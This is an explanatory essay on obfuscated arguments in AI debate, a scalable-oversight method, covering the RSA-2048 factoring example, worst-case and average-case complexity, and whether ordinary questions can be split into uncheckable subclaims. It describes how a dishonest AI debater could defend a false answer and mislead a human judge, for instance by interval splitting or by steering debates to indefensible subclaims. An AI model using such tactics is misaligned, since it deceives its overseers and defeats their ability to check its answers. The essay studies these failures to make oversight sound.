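# Worst-case and average-case hardness of obfuscated arguments in AI debate

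## What is an obfuscated argument in an AI debate?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training and checking AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which one wins. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of techniques for supervising AI systems whose work people could not check unaided.

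Debate relies on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw, and both debaters may know this, but neither can feasibly find it. Researchers can prove that such arguments exist for certain mathematical questions, but they are much less sure how often the arguments would come up on questions people want answered.

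### Why the judge needs a second system

Developers already train AI systems on human judgments, in which a rater compares two outputs and says which is better. This works as long as the rater can tell which is better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper rests on many small decisions, and nobody thought to write down some of the rules for making them, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. If the agent breaks that rule, a reader of the final text sees a single clean result. To catch the problem, the reader would have to go through the code and ask about analyses that the paper never mentions.

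*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay on the theory of debate, gives an older example from law. Robert Moses held no elected office, but he drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them did not notice. If an AI system drafted such a law, expert lawyers would have to check every line to produce feedback on a single training example.

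In a debate, a second system of about equal strength looks for the flaw, and the two narrow their dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, saying that a software library it calls does not behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

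A debater supports a claim with a decomposition, a set of subclaims that together are supposed to establish it. The opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, the debater splits it into further subclaims, and so on until they reach a statement the judge can check. All the possible splits form a tree, with the main claim at the top and the checkable statements, called leaves, at the bottom. The judge sees one path down the tree. If every claim splits into ten and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has a million leaves, and the judge reads six short exchanges and checks one leaf.

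The judge can check one leaf instead of a million only because the opponent chose which branches to follow. Suppose the decomposition is valid, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the subclaims are. Then a false main claim has at least one false subclaim, which has a false subclaim of its own, and so on down to a false leaf. An opponent who can recognise the false subclaim at every level will lead the judge to that leaf. If a capable opponent has tried this and the leaf turns out to be true, that is evidence for the whole tree, but the evidence is weak if the opponent was not capable or was not trying. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that a single transcript supports an answer only on the assumption that the other side played reasonably. The hope is that many rounds of training on such games produce systems that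 play this way.

### The 2018 result and its assumption

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. To study what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. They then asked which problems this judge could decide correctly if both debaters played perfectly.

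The judge alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one system can give it a solution to check, it can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. If two opposing systems take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include playing any board game of limited length perfectly and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

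In one of the paper's examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below an enormous number *x* and how many there are below *x*/2, which together give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob names a false one. Alice then states how many primes there are below the midpoint of that half, Bob again names a false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If *x* has 2,048 binary digits, this takes about 2,048 rounds, even though nobody could ever count the primes by listing them.

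Bob, however, has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and for that he needs the true counts. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can compute these counts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, under this assumption, the honest strategy may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which limits where the framework applies.

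Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and said that they did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. As Barnes and Christiano later explained in *Debate update* (2020), the more modest hope was that a trained system might have clever internal representations that let it know the answer to a question even though the full justification, in terms a person could follow, would be exponentially long. Debate would let the system unpack only the disputed part of the justification. After experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope had been too optimistic.

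### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, although neither knows where the flaws are. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it is so large that any naive search will probably miss them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which gives the judge nothing to check.

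Some honest arguments look the same to the judge as obfuscated ones. Suppose a true conclusion rests on a long conjunctive argument, meaning one that needs nearly all of its steps to hold. A few errors would invalidate it, and a random search would probably miss them. The dishonest debater can therefore claim that the argument contains errors it cannot locate. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it very probably has no flaw, and another who says it very probably has one.

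A small example shows how little a judge learns from checking one leaf of an argument tree. Suppose each claim splits in two, ten levels deep, which makes 1,024 leaves. All of them are true in the honest argument, and one is false in the obfuscated argument. If the opponent doesn't know where the false leaf is, it can only guess which path to follow, so the judge will always reach a true leaf in the honest case and will reach one with probability 1,023/1,024 in the dishonest case. Seeing a true leaf should therefore raise the judge's odds that the argument is sound by only about 0.1%. It would take about 710 debates along random paths to have an even chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone able to run that many checks could skip the debate, have both sides write out their arguments in full, and check every step.

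The definition also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in its argument if there were one. This condition matters for the factoring example. If the judge believed this claim, the opponent's failure to point out a flaw would be strong evidence for the argument. The honest debater may be unable to convince the judge because the claim is false, because the debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the debater knows it is true for reasons that can't be presented in a debate, such as intuition from seeing thousands of similar problems.

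In 2020, Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with having pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that, in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose, in a form that was hard to tell from honest play.

They also restated the problem in terms of the 2018 theorem. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA is close to NP and contains the problems for which a complete proof of reasonable length could be written out and checked by an efficient algorithm that may use randomness. So in the worst case, the second debater adds very little to what one system could achieve by writing out its whole proof.

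### Completeness and soundness

Theorists judge a debate protocol, meaning the rules of the game and how the judge scores it, by two properties. A protocol has completeness if a debater with a true claim can win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. It has soundness if an opponent with comparable computing power can beat a debater with a false claim, whatever that debater does. Most of the difficulty comes from limiting the opponent to comparable computing power, since the 2018 theorem already provides soundness when the opponent's computing power is unlimited.

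It is easy to get either property by giving up the other. If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody has exhibited a flaw, honest debaters always win with true claims, but dishonest debaters who have learned to obfuscate also win with false ones. If the judge instead rejects every argument that is large and fragile enough to hide a flaw, obfuscated arguments fail, but so does a true answer that a system can only support with a long chain of steps, and training will teach the system to stop giving such answers. The obfuscated arguments problem is the difficulty of getting both properties at once. Later protocols achieve both for restricted classes of arguments, some with a guarantee that holds for each question and others with one that holds only on average over questions.

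### Factoring a large number

In a clear example from cryptography, two systems debate whether the number RSA-2048 is prime. This published number has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits, and is the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified.

It is easy to find out whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number, called a base, and uses it in a short calculation that always comes out a certain way if the number under test is prime. If the number is composite, at least three quarters of the possible bases give a different result, so a few tries will almost always expose it. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second. The test shows that a composite number has factors but gives no usable hint about what they are.

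The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little below $2^{1024}$, so the debater only needs to claim that no number from 2 up to the square root divides it. The debater splits this into two subclaims, that the lower half of the range contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. Exactly one of RSA-2048's two prime factors lies below the square root, so exactly one subclaim is false. The honest debater knows this, but not which one, and has to pick one to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half into two quarters of the original range and claims that neither contains a factor, and the process repeats.

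Each round halves the number of candidates. Starting from about $2^{1024}$ of them, the debaters need

$$\log_2\left(2^{1024}\right) = 1024$$

rounds to get down to a single number, which the judge can try to divide into RSA-2048. If the honest debater is guessing, it must guess right every time to arrive at the factor, and the probability of that is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1024} = 2^{-1024} \approx 10^{-308}.$$

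In practice the judge always ends up with a number that does not divide RSA-2048, just as the dishonest debater said.

When each range is cut into equal halves, the honest debater can do slightly better than guess. Both debaters know that the factor is a prime of 1,024 binary digits, so it cannot be in the lower half of the range, and the first choice is easy. Barnes and Christiano remove this advantage by letting the dishonest debater place each cut where a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side. Counting only primes of the right length leaves roughly $2^{1013}$ candidates, which saves the honest debater about ten rounds out of 1,024. Cutting each range into more than two pieces shortens the path but makes each guess harder, so the overall chance of guessing correctly stays the same.

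To do reliably better, the honest debater would need a way to tell which part of a range contains the factor. Applying any such method 1,024 times yields the factor itself, so winning reliably is as hard as factoring the number. The dishonest debater does not know the factors either, but it does not need to locate them, because it only has to write down the boundaries of some intervals.

The factoring records set in 2026 do not threaten the example. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit challenge number in September. On December 1 the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed that as the public record and estimated that RSA-2048 would be some 35 billion times harder to factor with the best classical method. If ordinary computers became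 able to factor numbers of the size used in the example, the dishonest debater could choose a longer number, which would make factoring much harder and the primality test only a little slower.

### Why the example's authors set it aside

Barnes and Christiano introduced the factoring case as a simplistic illustration and said they did not expect it to cause problems in a real debate. The honest debater can argue that the number is composite because the number fails a primality test, and can support this with a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains a mistake it cannot locate, so on the surface the two positions are nearly symmetrical.

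But a proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and checking it takes far less work than searching through $2^{1024}$ numbers. Barnes told Filan that a mistake in the proof, if there were one, would be a lot easier to find than the factors. So when a capable opponent has looked for a mistake and found none, the judge has good reason to think that there is none. A failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is almost no evidence that it has none, because nobody expects to find one either way. An honest debater could probably explain this difference to a judge, and then the further condition in the definition would no longer hold. Barnes and Christiano thought that the rules could also forbid dishonest arguments of this recognisable type.

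They worried more about arguments in which the two sides look more alike, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Their own evidence came from the physics debates, and Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can do this in general.

If factoring is as hard as it appears to be, no theorem can guarantee that plain recursive debate gives the right answer to every easy question, because the factoring example is an easy question on which it fails. A reader's comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that few other questions may behave this way. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over a great many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but might often be hard elsewhere, perhaps recognisably so. A reply in the same thread notes that factoring has an extremely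 wide gap between having nothing and having a factor. In a task such as finding the best available option, more effort usually turns up a somewhat better answer, which an opponent with extra resources could show to the judge.

RSA-2048 was also created so that nobody would find its factors, and Barnes and Christiano picked it by hand. Pull requests and medical studies usually aren't designed to hide an answer. Does an honest debater have the same difficulty when the debate is about one of those?

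## What does it mean for finding the flaw to be hard in the worst case or on average?

Complexity theorists have faced a version of this question since the 1970s. They usually classify a problem by its hardest inputs, so a problem with a few hard inputs gets the same label as one that is hard throughout. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, complained that such a label can be nearly meaningless as a guide to difficulty in real life. For example, two problems can both be NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for either would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Yet people may quickly solve one of them on most of the inputs they meet and make no progress on the other.

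Satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, is to find values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that algorithms for satisfiability have become so good that students now have to search for inputs that defeat them. In another post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he adds that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm, could be true even if existing solvers work fine on every input anyone cares about.

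New worst-case theorems can also leave practice unchanged. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a separate OpenAI result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a restricted form of satisfiability takes exponential time on its hardest inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

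### The order of the quantifiers

Write *n* for the length of the question. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm *A* fails on some question *x*:

$$\forall A\ \ \exists x:\quad A(x)\ \text{is wrong}.$$

The algorithm is fixed before the question is chosen, so different algorithms may fail on different questions. No problem could meet the condition if it required a single question that every algorithm fails on, because for any given question, some algorithm has the right answer stored and simply prints it. Even for RSA-2048, some one-line program prints the factors, although nobody knows which program. Strictly speaking, hardness is therefore a property of a family of questions of growing length, and "the hardest question" means the one that a given algorithm handles worst.

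For hardness on average, the distribution comes before the algorithm. Let $D_n$ be a way of drawing questions of length *n* at random. A problem is hard on average if

$$\exists D\ \ \exists \delta>0\ \ \forall A:\quad \Pr_{x\sim D_n}\big[A(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big]\ \ge\ \delta\quad\text{for infinitely many } n.$$

In words, there is a single distribution *D* of questions, fixed in advance, on which every efficient algorithm errs with probability at least δ at infinitely many question lengths. In a debate, *D* has to be μ, the distribution of questions that come up in training or use, so what matters is whether finding flaws is hard under μ.

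Because δ can be small, a problem on which every efficient method fails 1% of the time counts as hard on average, even if most of its questions are easy. Cryptographers need much more, because nearly every key they generate has to be hard to break. Impagliazzo stresses this difference between a problem that is not easy and a problem that is difficult.

The same task can be easy under one distribution of inputs and infeasible under another. Dividing by every prime below one million finds a factor for about 96% of randomly chosen large whole numbers, since half of them are even, a third are multiples of three, and so on. The same method never finds a factor when the number is a product of two random 1,024-bit primes.

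### Pairing a problem with a distribution

In the 1980s, Leonid Levin made the input distribution part of the theory by defining a distributional problem as a computational problem together with a distribution over its inputs. The version most researchers now use has one distribution for each input length, and an efficient algorithm must be able to sample from it by turning random bits into inputs with the right probabilities.

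Without the sampling condition, any problem that is hard in the worst case would also be hard on average for some distribution. One could list the efficient algorithms and define a distribution that puts all its weight on a question the first algorithm fails on at some lengths, a question the second fails on at others, and so on. Every algorithm would then fail at infinitely many lengths, but possibly on questions that no feasible process would produce. The condition seems harmless for debate, because people and AI systems produce their questions in limited time, but nobody can write down the distribution of those questions. Impagliazzo makes the same point about inputs in practice, and warns that studying an algorithm on a mathematically convenient distribution tells us little about them.

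Levin also had to define "easy on average", and average running time turned out to be a poor measure. Suppose an algorithm takes *n* steps on almost all inputs and $2^n$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n}$ of them. Its average time is about *n* + 1. If a second procedure takes the square of that time on each input, its average is more than $2^n$, so a polynomial slowdown makes an easy problem hard. Levin's definition instead requires the fraction of inputs needing more than *T* steps to shrink at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/*T*. As Impagliazzo explains, anyone searching for hard inputs by random sampling must then spend time polynomially related to the time the solver will need, so the person setting the problem gets at most a polynomial advantage.

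An algorithm can also fail on its rare bad inputs in two ways, and *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP* (Impagliazzo, 2011) uses separate classes for them. An errorless heuristic either answers correctly or reports failure, while an ordinary heuristic may return a wrong answer without warning. An honest debater that recognizes its failure can at least tell the judge that it has not located the flaw, but one that fails without warning will dispute a true subclaim and lose the debate on it.

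### Professor Grouse's revenge

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper illustrates this with a story about the teacher who told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Impagliazzo calls him Professor Grouse and imagines him obsessed with finding a problem that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he can only set problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether he can succeed depends on open questions about computation, and Impagliazzo sorts the possible answers into five worlds.

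In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something close to it is true. Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method for checking a solution into a method for finding one.

In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but every NP problem is easy on average under any distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample. Hard instances are therefore hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Impagliazzo first suggests that Heuristica is as good as Algorithmica for practical purposes, since the problems we meet in real life presumably don't come from an intractable search for hard instances.

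He then gives a reason for doubt. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time *T* to think up and 2*T* to solve, the second appears after 3*T*. Since it took 3*T* to think up, it takes 6*T* to solve, so the third appears after 9*T*. The tenth appears after $3^9T$, nearly 20,000 times as long as the first took to think up. A deep debate is similar because each subclaim builds on all the moves before it. Unlike the problems that come up in ordinary life, these subclaims may also come from a dishonest debater, who has a motive to make them hard to check.

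In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that are hard on average, but he cannot solve them either, because one-way functions do not exist there. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so Grouse could use one to start from a secret solution and compute a hard problem that it solves. Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds, since it has hard problems and no way to build cryptography on them. In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, and Grouse can humiliate Gauss with a problem whose solution he already knows. Cryptomania adds public-key cryptography, which lets Grouse and a favourite pupil agree on such a problem while talking openly in front of Gauss.

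A dishonest debater needs less than Grouse does. Grouse must eventually produce the solution, but the debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in its obfuscated argument is, and would prefer that nobody find it. So Pessiland's unsolved problems, which are useless to a cryptographer, might be enough for a dishonest debater, provided it can be certain that a flaw exists.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest match to the real world, because RSA seemed secure, but he warned against treating that as an axiom. If we do live in Cryptomania, people can generate hard questions when they set out to, but nearly every pull request could still be easy, so the matter would remain unsettled for debates.

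### From the worst case to the average

Some problems are as hard on average as they are in the worst case. This can be shown by random self-reduction, which turns any given question into a random one, solves the random one, and converts its answer into an answer to the original.

The discrete logarithm is the classic case. Fix a large prime *p* and a number *g* whose powers, taken modulo *p*, run through all the numbers from 1 to *p* − 1. Given *h*, the task is to find the exponent *a* for which $h = g^a$ modulo *p*. Pick a random number *r* from 0 to *p* − 2 and compute

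$$h' = h\cdot g^{r} = g^{a+r} \pmod p.$$

Whatever *h* is, *h′* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to *p* − 1. Solving the problem for *h′* and subtracting *r* from the result gives *a* (modulo *p* − 1). With *p* = 11, *g* = 2 and *h* = 9, the choice *r* = 7 gives *h′* = 8. Since 8 is $2^3$, *a* is 3 − 7 = −4, which is the same as 6 modulo 10. This is correct, because $2^6 = 64$ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11.

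Now suppose a program finds only 1% of the discrete logarithms for some *p* and *g*. Anyone can run it on 500 disguised copies of a question and check each answer by raising *g* to that power. The chance that at least one answer is correct is above 99%. So for a fixed *p* and *g*, if some values of *h* are hard for every efficient method, then every efficient method fails on almost all values.

This does not prove that any of them are hard. Impagliazzo (2011) notes that complexity theory gives no reason to believe such problems are hard in the worst case, and that their self-reducibility might even be a sign that they are easy. People believe they are hard because years of attacks have failed. In November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI labs would soon release a major theoretical advance in breaking ciphers, though not one that would endanger any system now in use.

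The disguise works because multiplying by a random power of *g* turns the question into a random one whose answer has a simple relation to the original answer. But there is no evident way to turn a particular pull request into a random one whose bugs would reveal the bugs in the original. So even if some pull requests have flaws that no feasible search would find, this kind of argument doesn't show that typical ones do.

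Worst-case hardness is also known to imply average-case hardness for whole classes above NP. If PSPACE contains any problem that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve, it contains one that is hard on uniformly random inputs. PSPACE is also the class that debate reaches in the 2018 theorem, so this result applies within debate's theoretical range. The proofs encode a hard function with an error-correcting code, a redundant representation from which one can recover the original even when parts are wrong. Any algorithm that computes most of the encoded function correctly can then be used to compute the original function on every input. The random inputs are positions in this encoding, which people would have no reason to ask an AI system about.

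For NP, the implication remains open. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, consider it a central unsolved problem. They work on the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, which they regard as a necessary earlier step. This larger class contains the problems that a debate with a fixed number of moves could settle under perfect play. In the best result so far, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every one has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. This is only slightly better than exponential time, and the full implication requires polynomial time.

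Part of the difficulty is that the usual proof techniques cannot show that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Impagliazzo's 2011 paper constructs an oracle, an imaginary device that every algorithm may consult, relative to which all of NP is easy on average but some NP problem still needs circuits of exponential size. Any proof of the implication must therefore use an argument that fails when algorithms can consult such oracles, and most arguments in complexity theory still hold in that setting. Random self-reduction probably won't work for NP-complete problems either, since several theorems show that if the known kinds did, there would be consequences most theorists disbelieve. Worst-case hardness of NP does imply the weaker statement that each fixed efficient algorithm has its own easily generated supply of inputs on which it fails.

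### When the flaw certainly exists

In most NP problems, part of the difficulty is not knowing whether there is anything to find. A debate about a false claim with a valid decomposition is different, because a false leaf must exist. Write *y* for a possible flaw, described by its path through the tree, and $V(x,y)=1$ if the judge's check confirms it. Suppose also that the dishonest debater splits claims by some fixed efficient procedure, so that *x* determines the whole tree. The obfuscated case then looks like this:

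$$\forall x\ \exists y:\ V(x,y)=1,\quad\text{and yet}\quad \forall A:\ \Pr_{x\sim D_n}\big[V(x,A(x))=1\big]\ \text{is tiny}.$$

A search problem is total if every input has a solution, and TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions are easy to check. One example is computing a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

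*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) shows that knowing a solution exists does not, in general, make it easier to find. If NP contains a problem that is hard on average at every sufficiently large input length, then one-way functions exist, or TFNP contains a problem that is hard on average, or both. In either case, an efficient algorithm can generate questions that all have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can reliably solve. However, the resulting problem may be hard only at infinitely many input lengths, rather than at every sufficiently large one.

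The proof treats the search as a game between a challenger and a solver. The challenger sends many random instances of the hard problem, and the solver wins by solving at least a third of them. Because some instances have no solution, even a solver with unlimited computing power will occasionally lose by chance. A standard technique adds a round to the game so that an unlimited solver can always win. The game must then be reduced to a single challenge and response. The classic method for this can fail when only limited computing power keeps the solver from winning, but the proof shows that it works if one-way functions do not exist. In the reduced game, every random challenge has a winning response, but no efficient solver can find one. Finding a winning response is therefore a total search problem that is hard on average.

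In Pessiland, then, total search problems are hard on average. A debater there could get a question that certainly has a solution, but one that nobody knows or can find, including whoever posed the question. Such a question is easy to turn into a debate. The dishonest debater claims that no solution exists and splits this into the subclaims that no solution begins with 0 and that no solution begins with 1. An honest debater who could always choose a false subclaim would spell out a solution digit by digit, as in the factoring example.

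So if NP is hard on average at all, there is some distribution of questions on which plain recursive debate often fails. As with the primality test, an honest debater might still win by explaining why a solution must exist, if the judge can follow the explanation. The theorem also shows only that such a distribution exists, and it may look nothing like μ.

### Question, subclaims and opponent

"Worst case" and "average case" are ambiguous when applied to a debate, because they can apply to the question, the subclaims or the opponent. The question may be arbitrary or drawn from μ. A result may have to hold at every subclaim or only at those that tend to come up in a debate. The opponent may use any feasible strategy or only those that particular people or trained systems use.

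For the question and the opponent, the quantifiers separate the cases cleanly. Let *H* be an honest debater's method, *O* an opponent's strategy and ε the error rate. A per-question guarantee has the form

$$\exists H\ \ \forall O\ \ \forall x:\quad H\ \text{beats}\ O\ \text{on}\ x,$$

and an average-case guarantee has the form

$$\exists H\ \ \forall O:\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H\ \text{beats}\ O\ \text{on}\ x\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

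The average-case version still covers every feasible opponent. The opponent may know μ and adapt its play to the question, but it cannot choose the question. Theorists define completeness and soundness to hold whatever the other side does, so a proof that a protocol works on average usually averages only over questions.

Subclaims are harder to predict, because the debaters create them. In the tree with a million leaves, an honest debater with a true claim might be able to defend 99.9% of them. A random path would almost always end at a leaf the debater can defend, but an opponent who can recognise the other thousand will lead the debate to one of them every time. Impagliazzo describes a similar problem in chip design. A program that checks whether a circuit does its job may work on most circuits, but a designer wants the smallest circuit that does the job, and such circuits are so unusual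 that the program might fail on them. Debaters searching for the best move could likewise reach subclaims on which a method that works well on average fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by averaging over μ in the first round and over the distribution produced by the debaters' moves in each later round. Their proof bounds an average discrepancy by a small number δ in every round and sums these bounds over the debate. Errors on subclaims that rarely come up add little to the average, while errors on subclaims that the opponent keeps returning to count in full.

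| Question | Subclaims | Opponent's strategy | What a guarantee of this kind would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | Worst | Every question, with no errors on any subclaim, against any feasible opponent. Plain recursive debate cannot offer this if factoring is hard. |
| Worst | Average | Worst | Each question separately, allowing errors on subclaims that rarely come up in play. |
| Average | Worst | Worst | All but a share ε of questions, with no errors on any subclaim of the others. |
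| Average | Average | Worst | Questions drawn from μ and subclaims as play produces them, against any feasible opponent. The analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues averages in this way. |
| Average | Average | Average | Questions drawn from μ, as particular people or models debate them. Experiments usually measure this. |

A debate over an ordinary pull request combines an average-case question with a worst-case opponent, because the dishonest debater still chooses how to break its claim that the code is correct into smaller claims.

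## Can an ordinary question be broken into subclaims nobody can check?

The factoring example shows that recursive debate can fail on one family of questions. To conclude that it would also fail on pull requests or medical studies, one needs four premises:

1. For some questions, a dishonest debater can defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument.
2. Such questions make up a sizeable share of the question distribution μ.
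3. Training leads debaters to find these arguments and use them.
4. On the same questions, honest arguments look no better to the judge than obfuscated ones.

If all four are true, the judge's verdicts on the affected questions carry almost no information, and training on them gives a system no reason to prefer the true answer. The share of questions that obfuscation spoils is a product:

$$\Pr[\text{can be obfuscated}]\times\Pr[\text{debater does it}\mid\text{it can}]\times\Pr[\text{judge cannot tell}\mid\text{debater does it}].$$

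With made-up values of 20%, 50% and 50%, that would be 5% of all questions.

If factoring is hard, the factoring example proves that some questions can be broken into subclaims nobody can check, but it doesn't show how common such questions are. It gives some support to the premise about training, because a list of intervals takes almost no effort to write. It counts against the premise about how honest arguments look, because the honest debater can offer a short proof that the primality test works.

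The evidence for the last two premises comes from elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to end in obfuscation in some settings, because obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the 2020 debates between people. Barnes and Christiano explain why honest arguments might look no better than obfuscated ones. Experts often reach answers through shortcuts based on experience. In a debate, they must either justify the shortcuts to the judge or make the whole argument without them, and either can take a great many steps. Barnes and Christiano believe experts can rightly be 90% confident in far more answers than they could justify to that level in a reasonable time, using steps a layperson can check.

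Honest arguments can also be fragile. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that most practical computations have at least one step where a mistake could ruin the whole result. For example, a debater might begin by spelling out a vague question in more detail. If it gets this wrong, all the evidence it then collects may be about a different question.

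### What a trained system can know

There is good reason to doubt that the affected questions are common. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) bound the mistakes debaters make while learning what a judge will accept. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of computation, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically exist. They argue that because an AI system is such a computer, it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as every problem in NP), however superhuman it becomes.

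Yet some systems already seem to solve NP-hard problems. Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In simplified mathematical models, finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary sequence is NP-hard. Lechner and colleagues think AlphaFold succeeds because it has learned something about the distribution of natural proteins. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, living things use only a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible sequences, with a few thousand families of folds, and these sequences look almost nothing like the inputs used in NP-hardness proofs.

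Lechner and colleagues conclude that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Their argument also gives less reason to expect obfuscation on ordinary questions. An honest debater can defend only answers it knows. If it knows them because of regularities in the questions it has seen, those questions have a structure that RSA-2048 was designed not to have. The same regularities may help it find flaws. A system that has read millions of pull requests has probably learned where bugs tend to occur, even if no efficient algorithm finds every bug in every program.

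Protein folding shows how this could work. Suppose, for simplicity, that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest energy and that the judge can compute the energy of any given shape. A dishonest debater claims that some wrong shape has the lowest energy. It divides all the other shapes into regions and claims that none of them contains a shape with lower energy. An honest debater with AlphaFold's abilities can predict the natural shape, so it knows which region to dispute in each round, and the debate ends with the judge comparing two energies. The honest debater wins because it can predict the shape that refutes the false claim, whereas a primality test can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors.

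### Easy questions with hard subclaims

A question can be common and well within an AI system's abilities even when it is broken into subclaims that are neither. For example, whether RSA-2048 is prime is an easy question, and the difficulty appears only when the dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals. Lechner and colleagues' argument limits which questions a system can answer, but averaging over μ covers the opening question, not the subclaims the dishonest debater then chooses.

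Learned knowledge may be especially vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano describe a model whose concepts let it answer a question quickly but don't help it with an opponent's argument, because that argument has a very different structure. A system that has learned from many examples which drugs work may have learned nothing about the particular chain of biochemical claims its opponent has put together. If it bases its answer on having seen many similar cases, it may also have no short argument of its own. A system that relies more on learned patterns is therefore less like a solver of worst-case puzzles, but its true answers may be harder to defend step by step.

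*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes a natural distribution, which might be the questions people normally receive, from an induced distribution, which is the questions at the leaves of debates once the debaters have learned to play well. Even if human judges answer 99% of natural questions correctly, trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to an unusual kind of question within the other 1%, just as they could steer it to the few leaves an honest debater cannot defend. Researchers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one.

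Barnes and Christiano also give a construction from formal logic that works for any false claim *F*, however easy *F* is to refute. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely and offers two subclaims:

$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

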